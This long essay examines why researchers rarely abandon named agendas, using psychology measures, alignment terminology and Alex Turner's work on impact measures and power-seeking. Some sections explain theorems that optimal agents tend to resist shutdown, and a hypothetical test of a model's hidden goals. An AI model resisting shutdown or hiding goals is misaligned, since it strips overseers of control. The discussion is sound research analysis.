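Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, applied the joke to questionnaires and other tests. They found that psychologists use most measures only once or twice. In the American Psychological Association's database, 11 different tests of self-efficacy share one name, 15 tests of job satisfaction share another, and 19 questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains what people do by what they intend, share a third. Elson and colleagues blame this partly on researchers promoting "their own brands" and partly on the difficulty of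 finding an existing measure in a large, scattered literature.

They also calculated how evenly psychologists spread their work over the available measures. If there are n measures and a share pᵢ of all uses goes to measure i, the index is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

For example, if a field has four tests and uses each 25 times, the index is 100 per cent. If it uses one test 97 times and the others once each, the index is about 12 per cent. The index would fall if a field were gradually agreeing on standard measures, but Elson and colleagues found no such trend. Several of the same researchers later examined about 30 years of records in more detail in *A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025). They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year, and that the literature is becoming more fragmented.

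Wulff and Mata report that the association's test database contains more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, or little more than one measure per construct. Many of these constructs probably overlap. Wulff and Mata also describe an analysis that used language models to compare the wording of personality tests and led to a proposed version with 75 per cent fewer constructs. But things with similar descriptions can still differ. For example, feeling stressed is not the same as having high levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

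Some psychologists think the variety is useful. Iliescu and colleagues, in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (2024), reply to Elson and colleagues that the many tests of general mental ability agree closely with one another, which is a good reason to think they measure something real. Bowling and colleagues accept that a young field needs to try out many names. Personality researchers once treated prudence, dependability and will to achieve as separate constructs, and later absorbed them into conscientiousness. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) argues that critics have concentrated on superfluous names and given too little attention to cases where a shared name hides a real difference.

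These counts show that psychologists like coining names and seldom adopt each other's, but not that they cling to the names they coin. The closest evidence for that comes from Bowling and colleagues, who discuss research on aggression at work, where "incivility", "abusive supervision" and "social undermining" overlap heavily. Reviewers documented the overlap more than ten years ago, and psychologists have the statistical tools to sort it out, but few have tried. Bowling and colleagues suggest that researchers may not want to insult colleagues who are "wedded" to one of the constructs. This is a guess about motives, and it concerns other researchers' tact more than the founders' stubbornness. If it is right, naming an idea can discourage other people from testing it, even if its author would have accepted the result.

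Alignment researchers run into both fallacies. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* criticizes the term "AI alignment" for having two meanings: getting an AI system to do what its owner intends, and giving it goals that lead to good outcomes. Related ideas can also go by different names. The Shallow Review's entry on natural abstractions refers readers to "feature universality", "convergent abstractions" and several other labels. Philosophers have long debated a similar idea, which they call natural kinds. However, many philosophers would not count cars as a natural kind, whereas Jenner and colleagues think cars are probably a natural abstraction.

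These are examples, not measurements like those in psychology. The Shallow Review's list of roughly 70 agendas is a partial census, but its compilers had already grouped similar work together, so it can't show how often researchers have coined two names for one idea. Someone could measure this by removing the labels from a few hundred descriptions of alignment projects and asking specialists to sort them by what they claim. If they put two agendas in the same pile, that would suggest a jangle, while splitting one agenda between several piles would suggest a jingle.

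### Names that assume the answer

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers not to name parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands. McDermott proposed calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that it understood anything.

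Turner quotes this warning at length and argues that people who write about AI risk have ignored it. One of his main examples is "reward", the number that programmers use to adjust an AI system during training. The word suggests the system wants the reward, as a dog wants a biscuit, when the number may only change how the system behaves. Turner objects to "optimal", "agent" and "utility" for similar reasons. His list also includes "power-seeking", the subject of his own dissertation, a line of work he had since moved away from.

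He recommends replacing such words with exact descriptions, at least in one's own thinking. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to these "word games", and he believes that much of the case for accidental catastrophe from AI depends on them.

Several commenters agreed that the words can mislead but not that the case for AI risk depends on them. One replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in a well-known argument and maintained that the argument still worked. Another preferred criticising bad arguments to policing vocabulary. He uses "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average and didn't want to have to prove it every time. Turner answered that he hadn't judged people by their words alone. He had talked to them and found that their mistakes in reasoning matched the misleading words. This is one person's impression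 from conversations he presumably didn't record or count.

Exact descriptions can also mislead. A commenter pointed out that nobody has a satisfactory account of what agency is, so someone who replaces "agent" with "trained by reinforcement learning" may feel they have settled a question when they have only switched to a different one. One reader who broadly agreed with Turner thought "shard" belonged on the list of confusing terms.

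Turner's argument applies to Brandt's case. A ledger is supposed to be an accurate record, so the name "ledger training" suggests that the model's account of its reasons is true. The test with hidden goals was needed to check whether it was true. If Brandt had called the method G0034, she and her readers might have asked for such a test sooner. Even without concerns about pride or reputation, a flattering name can keep its author from noticing that the work has failed, so the author never considers conceding.

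### The name and the fame

A name also makes failure easier to point out. Jenner and colleagues could set out the claims in Wentworth's agenda, prove versions of some of his theorems and complain about the lack of major experiments because everyone knew which body of work they meant. If Wentworth had spread the same ideas across his posts without a name, a critic would first have had to show that they formed a single theory, and he could have replied that he never held it. Likewise, the Shallow Review can put an agenda in its Graveyard only if people can recognise the agenda.

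Evidence from psychology and the study of science suggests that conceding can be hard or damaging even without a coined name. The people who guessed the number of peas in a bowl became committed to their estimates within minutes, and scientists lose citations after retracting papers whether or not they are known for a framework. A person can also give up a name with little difficulty. One commenter on Turner's essay, who posts under the username "mesaoptimizer", a term for a trained model that has developed its own goals and pursues them, wrote in passing that he no longer endorses the term or the concept. He hadn't built a career on having invented it.

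The drawbacks are therefore probably due more to fame than to the name, at least those that come from other people. With the same name and the same evidence against the method, Brandt can drop ledger training in an afternoon if thirty people have heard of it, but she may lose invitations, students and a grant if three thousand have.

But the name does affect what Brandt becomes known for. Funders who know her only as the inventor of ledger training have little reason to keep supporting her once it fails. She could have reduced this risk by naming her research question (whether a model's written reasons can expose its hidden goals) and giving her method a dull label such as "version 3". She would have been known for a question that stayed open after the test failed, although she might have received fewer invitations to talk about it.

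## Forum series and dissertations built on one programme

Alignment researchers who spend years on one agenda often write it up as a forum series, a doctoral dissertation or both. How they publish it may affect how easily they can leave it. Nadia Brandt could stop using the name "ledger training", but her fourteen posts would still be online and some readers would be waiting for the fifteenth. Alex Turner wrote up his work on side effects and power-seeking in both forms. Soon after finishing, he said that he should have stopped much earlier.

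### What a series asks of its author

A series commits its author to writing more. The first parts usually define terms and explain why the problem matters, and the main result comes later. An author who loses confidence halfway through can finish the series without believing in it, leave it unfinished, or use the next part to explain what went wrong.

Turner began *Reframing Impact*, a LessWrong series, in July 2019 under his username, TurnTrout. The series covers why some things seem like a big deal to people, whether most agents do best by seeking power, and how to avoid the catastrophes that might follow. In one part, he called his method "conceptually" a solution to the problem of measuring an AI system's impact on the world. He warned that he had not yet turned the concept into a working system, but thought it seemed possible, and promised "more on that later". That public promise gave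 him a reason to keep working on the method, at least until the later part was done.

A series also gathers followers, and the author can see from their votes what they want more of. Eight of the first nine parts of *Reframing Impact* have scores between 45 and 97. The other, about power-seeking, has a score of 160 and drew 39 comments. Turner later told readers that this part was practically irrelevant to alignment.

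Critics can reply to a post within minutes, but that doesn't always shorten the life of a bad idea, because an author who hears that a post is unconvincing can decide to explain the idea again in a sequel. When LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2018, Turner criticised his own first long post about the method, and another reader argued against including it in a collection of the year's best. But Turner mainly regretted how he had explained the idea, and he was writing *Reframing Impact* to explain it better.

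In one respect, a series commits its author less than a printed work, because the author can edit any part at any time. Brandt could put a warning at the top of all fourteen posts in an hour. She could also delete her boldest sentence, and only readers who remembered it would notice. People who read the posts years ago and never came back would see neither change.

### What a dissertation asks of its author

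A dissertation has to hold together as one piece of work. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has three chapters on limiting an AI system's side effects and two on why such systems might seek power. In the introduction, he connects them by explaining, truthfully, that he set out to understand side effects and that this led him to power-seeking. It would have been harder to add a sixth chapter arguing that the first three did not matter for the problem that had motivated them.

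Students also need an adviser who will accept the topic. Turner began his doctorate at Oregon State University in 2016 and had a difficult first year. He decided he would rather be expelled than miss a 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and he found a new adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, who would let him work on AI safety. In the dissertation he thanks Tadepalli for trusting him to follow his own directions "even before their sense was apparent". A student who has gone to that much trouble to get permission for a topic may not want to ask to change it two years later, but Tadepalli gave Turner so much freedom that he might well have agreed.

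The main text of Turner's dissertation is about 60 pages long, and the appendices, mostly proofs, add nearly 200 more. Much of what he had to learn for those proofs would be less useful on a different subject, whether or not anyone had heard of him or his method.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*, estimated how much researchers lose when they move away from their earlier work. They examined millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its authors had cited before:

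distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here, *a* is the list of how often the earlier papers cite each journal, and *b* is the same list for the new paper. The distance is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common.

Suppose Brandt's earlier papers cite a machine learning journal 40 times and a philosophy journal 30 times. Her new paper cites the philosophy journal 3 times and a psychology journal 4 times. The distance is

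1 − (40 × 0 + 30 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (50 × 5) = 1 − 90/250 = 0.64,

which is a fairly large move.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work became hits 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those furthest away. If the move itself caused the whole difference, a new subject would have to be about 3.4 times as promising as the old one to give the same chance of a hit. The gap has grown over the past five decades. It appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, so it would apply to new graduates too.

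People may change subject because their old work was going badly, in which case their later papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at researchers whom outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, had pushed or pulled into new areas, and again found a substantial penalty. An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, praised the data in an earlier version of the paper but thought Hill and colleagues had said too little about the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the pattern, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

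Applying the result to alignment research requires even more caution. Much of the work appears in forum posts, and leaving a well-cited method that will never make AI safe is a good decision even if nobody cites the researcher's next paper.

The penalty for changing subject gives researchers a reason, unrelated to pride, to keep working on the same one. Brandt would face it whether or not she admitted that ledger training had failed. It could therefore explain why a researcher changed subject late, but not why someone who had already moved on never said what was wrong with the old work.

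### Turner's method for avoiding side effects

Turner announced his method in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposed "a closed-form solution to low impact", meaning one that can be written as a formula. He added that the method seemed to take major steps towards removing an AI system's drives to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. He later wrote, in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, that he had written so much for the 2018 post that he hurt his wrists and could hardly type for some time.

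He called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduce it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* with the example of a factory robot that might spill paint or break expensive equipment while crossing the floor, because its designers didn't tell it not to. Correcting the instructions afterwards would not repair the equipment.

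AUP gives the robot some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the robot could pursue them. A robot that keeps its ability to do many arbitrary things will, with luck, also keep its ability to do whatever its designers turn out to want. For an action a in a situation s, the formulas are

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

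R is the reward for the task itself, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the robot could do on extra goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designers choose λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Say the robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. It has three random extra goals, two of which involve the vase. For simplicity, the table treats each route as one action. The detour earns less because it takes longer.

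| Action | Task reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Go straight through the vase | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Go round it | 0.8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The values of the three goals add up to 24 if the robot does nothing. With λ at 1, going through the vase is worth 1 − 9/24 ≈ 0.63 and going around it is worth 0.8 − 1/24 ≈ 0.76, so the robot takes the detour, whereas without the penalty it would break the vase.

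The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Designers don't want a robot to disable its own off switch, for example, and doing so would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than if it were about to shut down. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds, where five random extra goals were enough for it to generally prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent. But the simplest version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the consequences several steps further on.

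In September 2021, Turner discussed this work on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about alignment research. He said that in a follow-up study in larger and more complicated environments, a single random goal was enough, and the agent sometimes did better at its task than one without the penalty. But he was no longer very excited about using AUP to make a highly capable AI system safe. Even if the setting for permitted impact worked, he said, competing companies would be tempted to raise it a little more, and eventually somebody would raise it too far.

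The vase example shows how this could happen. If a company halves λ to 0.5, going through the vase is worth 1 − 0.5 × 9/24 ≈ 0.81 and going round it is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 1/24 ≈ 0.78, so the robot breaks the vase and finishes sooner than a competitor's more careful robot. Turner also told Filan that the approach didn't address whether a trained system would end up with the goals its designers intended. Neither objection depended on a new experiment, so in principle he could have raised both in 2018.

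### The power-seeking theorem

Turner told AXRP that he wrote his second main paper because, when he wrote the 2019 paper, he could not formally explain why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should also preserve the ability to pursue the right one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power by averaging how well an agent could do from its present position across many possible reward functions, which are rules that assign a reward to each state of the world.

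According to the theorem, if one choice leads to everything another choice offers, or an equivalent copy of it, and to further options, then the first choice is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the choice with more options as will favour the other.

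*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the popular part of the forum series, gives a simple example. An agent can take some candy now and stay with it for ever, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. If each of the three outcomes gets a random reward between 0 and 1, each has a one-in-three chance of being the best, so an agent that cares mainly about the long run should wait under two thirds of the possible reward functions. The agent has more power when it has more options, because the best of n such rewards averages n / (n + 1), which is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

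If shutdown is one of 100 possible final outcomes, and an agent can reach the other 99 only by staying on, then shutdown is best for about 1 reward function in 100. On this reasoning, an agent with almost any goal would resist shutdown, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Similarly, under most reward functions, the best way to play the video game Pac-Man is to avoid the ghosts, even if the reward has nothing to do with the game's usual score.

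The theorem covers agents that act optimally and fully observe their surroundings, which real AI systems seldom do. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to apply more widely. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, published the paper in 2021. A sequel dropped the requirement that agents act optimally and showed that many other ways of making decisions lead to power-seeking, provided that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them towards different outcomes.

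### The retrospective

Turner completed the dissertation in May 2022. In its introduction, he presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and admits that it does not reliably stop AI systems from seeking power. He leaves out the knob argument, which he had made publicly eight months earlier.

Later that year, before starting a postdoctoral position at Berkeley, he published a retrospective on his doctorate that began with his mistakes. He called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier". He was still proud of the papers and thought it remarkable that preserving one random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment.

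Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had developed an earlier impact measure, agreed in a reply that such measures had not been very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and said she had moved on from them too. But she asked why Turner wished he had stopped studying power-seeking sooner. Turner asked her to imagine a future historian writing that people might not have solved alignment without his work on power-seeking, and said this didn't sound like something that would happen. He added that the same trick can make almost any research look unimportant.

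Krakovna found the historian's sentence plausible. She thought other researchers might use Turner's definitions to build AI systems with no incentive to seek power, or only a safely limited one. She also found the work useful for persuading machine learning researchers that alignment is difficult, and had often referred DeepMind colleagues to the paper because a formal conference publication carried more weight with them than older, informal essays.

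She and János Kramár then extended the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutting down if it faces that choice in a new situation. Three years later, after Turner had left the agenda, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) was still examining exactly what Turner's theorems establish.

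### Shard theory and the disclaimers

Turner preferred a new idea from Quintin Pope, who had approached him a few months before the retrospective. Pope had asked why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward system works, don't stimulate their own. Evolution can't have prepared people for that temptation, so something about the way people form values seems to carry over well to new situations. If researchers understood how this works, they might get AI systems' values to carry over too. The idea grew into shard theory, which describes minds as collections of separate motives.

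After a few days, Turner's gut told him Pope was broadly right. He noticed that he was not letting himself think so, because believing that anyone might solve alignment seemed insufficiently sceptical. He gave the idea about a 5 per cent chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to a solution, and decided to publicise it quickly even though he would probably look a little silly.

This was a sensible gamble if success was worth enough. Suppose looking silly costs 1 unit of reputation and success brings a benefit of B. Speaking up is worthwhile when

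0.05 × B > 0.95 × 1,

so B has to be more than 19. For someone who thinks that the survival of humanity may depend on alignment, it obviously is. Telling people about the 5 per cent also makes any later concession cheaper, since an author who said that an idea would probably fail has less to take back when it does.

Turner then became convinced that his theorem paper rested on the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system wants, which he later criticised in *Dreams of AI alignment*. He first set out the argument at length in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he compares reward to a chisel that shapes the system. When a robot is rewarded for picking up litter, he argues, training strengthens whatever processes led it to do so. The robot may come to care about litter, tidiness or something else, but probably not mainly about the reward. If so, a theorem about which actions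 are optimal for most reward functions is a poor guide to what trained systems will do.

Turner and colleagues later added a footnote to the theorem paper explaining that they assume reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This is sometimes roughly true, as in chess when the only reward is for winning, and sometimes false. When Turner announced the sequel, he wrote that the first paper had made this mistake very strongly and the sequel less so, partly because he had edited it after changing his mind. He had been reluctant to announce the sequel because he feared encouraging bad arguments about AI systems that maximise a single quantity.

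On 16 May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that it could harm readers' intuitions and told anyone planning to read only one of his alignment posts to choose the one about reward instead. In one disclaimer he had approved of the theorem paper's gloomy tone about the risks of AI, but in September 2024 he added that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem.

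### How well the case fits the argument

Turner's case supports the first premise, that a name and a public series tie an idea to a person. It gives less support to the claim that this tie made failure hard to admit, since he admitted it bluntly, repeated the admission in several places, and attached it to the work readers were most likely to find.

He did describe social pressure. As a newcomer unsure of his credentials, he set out to win respect first, and that aim took hold more deeply than he realised. He worried about votes, about winning arguments, and about a commenter finding a gap in a post and tearing it apart. This was mostly fear of criticism, and he said little about feeling bound by past claims. Loyalty to AUP would have made him defend it, whereas fear of criticism can keep a researcher on an old agenda by making a new one frightening to start. It made him hesitate to announce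 anything bold and unfinished, and by his own account the old habit would have led him to hold back Pope's idea until he had worked out every detail.

Comfort also played a part. In 2019 Filan suggested that Turner put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself he should read more papers first. He went back to proving theorems because the work had clear boundaries and finishing a proof felt good. Wentworth's account of researchers who flinch from the hard part of a problem fits this better than an account based on reputation.

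His researcher identity seems to have rested more on his career than on AUP. He had thought of himself as an upstart alignment researcher, learning fast and making friends, and he felt that this story had broken when he injured his hands, even though the injury did not refute anything he had published. He could also keep that identity when he moved to shard theory, which may have made the move easier.

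In the retrospective, Turner writes that he became more pessimistic about older approaches once he was excited about Pope's idea, although he had found no specific new objection to them. He suspected he had been clinging to the hope that they would work because he didn't want to admit how confused he was. With something else to hope for, he could give them up. These approaches included iterated amplification and other people's proposals as well as AUP, so pride in his own work can't be the whole explanation. He might just have become more critical after seeing what he took to be a better idea. But if he was right about himself, researchers may find it easier to admit an approach's problems once they have another to move to, and funding them to explore alternatives could do more than urging them to be honest.

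The timing is harder to interpret. Turner wrote the retrospective soon after securing his degree and next job, as one would expect if the dissertation had been delaying a concession. But he had first encountered Pope's idea only that spring, and people often take stock when they finish something. He had also expressed doubts on a podcast while still a student, when keeping quiet would have been easier. By his own account, he recognised most of the relevant mistakes within a few months of publishing them, so most of the delay came before he knew there was anything to concede. Pressure to stay consistent might have slowed him at that earlier stage without his noticing, which a retrospective is poorly suited to detect.

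It is also unclear how much was lost through the delay. Turner thought he had spent years on the wrong problems. Krakovna, who knew the work well and had given up on impact measures herself, thought the half about power-seeking had been worthwhile. They disagreed about whether the work would ever help anyone make advanced AI safe, and no failed experiment settles that, because AUP did much of what the papers claimed and the theorem is still true.

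One person's story can't show how common any of this is, or what Turner would have done if he had never named the method. His new enthusiasm may also have distorted his memories, since old work tends to look worse to someone who has just found something better. His case is known because he wrote about it, whereas a student who quietly lost faith in a thesis, defended it anyway and took a job elsewhere would leave no written account. Testing whether the dissertation itself delays concessions would require interviewing doctoral students every few months during their work, along with researchers of similar experience who had no thesis to finish. If the students kept their doubts to themselves until after the defence and the others voiced theirs at once, the dissertation format would be a likely cause.

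## Whether scientists' attachment to their own hypotheses helps knowledge

Even if coining a name and writing a long series of posts make researchers slow to concede, the delay may not harm alignment research. Several philosophers of science have argued that a field does better when some of its members stick with ideas that look wrong, because early evidence is sometimes misleading and someone has to keep checking. A geologist had argued against such attachment before them.

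### Affection for a theory

Thomas Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), compared a scientist with a theory to a parent with a child. He thought affection begins as soon as someone offers an original explanation that seems satisfactory. From then on, their acceptance of the theory is "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative". Without realising it, they look for facts that fit, neglect those that don't, and press the theory and the facts to match each other. The explanation becomes what Chamberlin called a ruling theory, and the work then succeeds only if the theory happens to be true. On this account, fame can strengthen attachment but doesn't cause it, because attachment starts before the scientist has published anything or coined a name.

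Chamberlin's remedy was for scientists to think up every reasonable explanation at the start and treat them all as their own, knowing that some would soon be rejected. He added that the truth often combines several explanations. Geologists were arguing over whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes, and Chamberlin thought all three had contributed. A geologist devoted to the glacier explanation would never have measured how much the rivers contributed.

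Chamberlin admitted that the method of multiple working hypotheses has drawbacks. People who think along several lines at once find it hard to put their thoughts into words, and students prefer a single explanation, such as that glaciers scooped out the lakes. It is also harder to introduce a researcher at a conference if they partly favour three hypotheses than if they have a named agenda. Chamberlin himself became known for the Chamberlin-Moulton hypothesis about the origin of the Earth.

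Platt's *Strong Inference* (1964) turned this advice into a routine. A scientist lists the alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt, a biophysicist, believed that molecular biology and particle physics had advanced so quickly because people in those fields worked this way every day. In other fields he saw conflicts between men, "each with his single Ruling Theory". He expected that if scientists considered several hypotheses that were nobody's "personal property", the conflict would be only between ideas.

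Nadia Brandt could have started with three hypotheses about her models' written accounts: that they give a model's real reasons, that they are plausible text with no connection to its decisions, or that they are accurate except about goals the model has learned to hide. Her failed test counts against the first. To choose between the other two, she could change a fact that an account gives as the reason for an ordinary decision and see whether the decision changes. If she had published all three, the failure would have left her with two hypotheses and an experiment to run next. Turner likewise gave up his older hopes more easily once he had a new idea.

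Chamberlin and Platt offered little systematic evidence. Chamberlin appealed to other naturalists' experience of their own minds, and Platt compared whole fields, which differ in many ways besides their habits of reasoning. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* reports that Platt's article influenced fields from ecology to psychology but was severely criticised for idealising his favourite sciences and for its weak history and philosophy. One of Platt's own examples suggests that those sciences also moved fast because an experiment could settle a question overnight, which makes it easier to hold a hypothesis loosely. In that example, three physicists thought of a crucial experiment over supper and had the answer by four in the morning.

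### What the moon scientists said

Ian Mitroff interviewed more than 40 of the scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, four times each over three years. He wanted to know whether those who had committed to a theory of the moon before the first landing would give it up if the samples contradicted it. As Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the unbiased observer.

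The scientists also defended bias. One said that science reaches the right conclusion only if somebody argues for each side of the evidence, and that unbiased scientists would never make some of those arguments. Another thought that without commitment, nobody would have the energy to overcome the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the moon. The same scientist said that a good researcher still changes theories if most of the evidence goes the other way, and that theorists need commitment more than experimentalists do.

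Mitroff asked whom the new data were least likely to sway, and colleagues repeatedly named the same three scientists. Colleagues also regarded these three as the outstanding scientists of the programme. They rated the three as very creative and brilliant, but also as biased and rigid, and saw virtually no change in their positions over the three years. One colleague called one of the three a crackpot who did science more harm than good, while another thought science would be worse off without him.

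This is weaker support for attachment than it seems. People asked for an example of stubbornness think of someone famous, so a stubborn scientist of modest talent was unlikely to be named. Mitroff's article about the study, *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), describes the 42 participants as among the most prestigious people studying the rocks, so their habits, good or bad, hadn't ruined their careers. Mitroff also concedes that many of their reasons may be "nothing more than outright rationalizations". The need for energy shows only that scientists have to care about something, which could be the question rather than a particular answer.

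Some of what looked like attachment may have been publicity. "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in," one scientist told Mitroff, explaining that nobody listens to neutral statements. Another said that scientists must overcommit themselves to be heard, though not so far that colleagues call them crackpots. Scientists who do this are less convinced of their hypotheses than readers suppose, but they still have to retract the full public claim if they change their minds.

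### Two methods and a hundred researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that stubborn scientists can help their field because, if everyone sensibly backs the most promising idea, no one develops the alternatives. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher suggests that du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist, but that geology still benefited because he did.

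He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods, of which at most one will work. The chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k is how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, method A has a p of 0.6 and method B has a p of 0.3. If everyone uses A, they have about a 60 per cent chance of finding the structure. The best number of people to put on A is

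(100k + ln(0.6/0.3)) / 2k = (5 + 0.69) / 0.1 ≈ 57,

and with the other 43 on B the chance rises to 83 per cent. The first few dozen people on A do most of what can be done with it, so the rest are more useful elsewhere.

Researchers who each want to use the better method will never produce this split, but selfish ones may come close. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 use A, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning. The first person to switch to B has a chance of 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.05)), or about 1.5 per cent. People keep switching until 72 use A and 28 use B, when nobody can gain by switching. The group's chance of success is then 81 per cent, almost as high as possible.

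Kitcher works this out for ambition and mentions only briefly that perseverance, loyalty and personal investment might have similar effects. But prize seekers leave a crowded method because their share of the prize shrinks, whereas people who love a method stay however crowded it is. The next table shows the group's chance of success for several splits. In the last column, a bad test result has cut B's p to 0.05.

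| Researchers on A and B | B's p is 0.3 | B's p is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 72 and 28 | 81% | 62% |
| 57 and 43 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 and 90 | 53% | 29% |

If 90 people are devoted to B, the group does worse than if everyone had used A, even before the bad test. But the last column also gives the best argument for attachment. After the test, prize seekers would all leave B, because each has a better chance on A even with everyone working on it. If 28 stubborn people stay on B, the group's chance of success is about 2 percentage points higher than if they also switch to A.

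This attachment helps the group only if the researchers have no better method to move to. Suppose there is a method C, with a p of 0.2 and nobody working on it. The 28 people would add about 15 points to the group's chance of success by moving to C, compared with about 4 by staying on B. A field with many neglected ideas therefore loses more from each person who won't switch methods. Alignment research may be such a field, since several of its agendas have only a handful of staff.

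A famous founder can help in another way. In a second version of the model, a method makes little progress until enough people join, and the chance of success is

p × (3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

up to m people, after which more make no difference. If m is 30, one person who leaves A for B has a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize and would do better to stay put. But if the head of a laboratory brings 14 others along, they have a 15 per cent chance between them, or 1 per cent each, which beats the 0.6 per cent they had before. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of "local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. A well-known name might gather the necessary 15 people without anyone having to give orders, though it might also keep them together after the idea has failed.

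Kitcher assumes that the prize seekers know how many colleagues use each method and how likely each method is to work. He defends this as an idealised form of the rough judgements scientists make. The philosopher Michael Weisberg reports on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave. They conclude that the models don't support the claim that rewarding whoever makes a discovery first ensures the best division of labour.

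### Stubborn people who share their results

Kitcher's chemists already know each method's chance of success. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which researchers learn about the methods by using them. He introduced it with the history of stomach ulcers, which doctors had for decades attributed to either bacteria or acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his stain didn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial hypothesis for over 20 years. Hardly anyone had acted unreasonably, but too many researchers had relied on a single careful study. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that a bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

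In the model, researchers choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then learns from their own results and their neighbours'. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results. This is because one unlucky run could put everybody off the better method at once, and nobody learns anything more about a method once everyone has stopped using it.

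Stubbornness can prevent this. In the model, a researcher's opinion of a method works like a memory of α past successes and β failures, so after s successes in n new trials their estimate is

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose two researchers both start out thinking a method works half the time and its rival works 49 per cent of the time. One has an α and β of 2, and the other, who is more stubborn, has 3,000 for each. The first method then has a poor run, with 480 successes in 1,000 trials. The open-minded researcher's estimate falls to 482/1,004, or 48.0 per cent, and they switch. The stubborn one's falls to 3,480/7,000, or 49.7 per cent, and they carry on. If the run was bad luck, they will probably find out from further trials. If the method really is that poor, they will give up after seven such runs.

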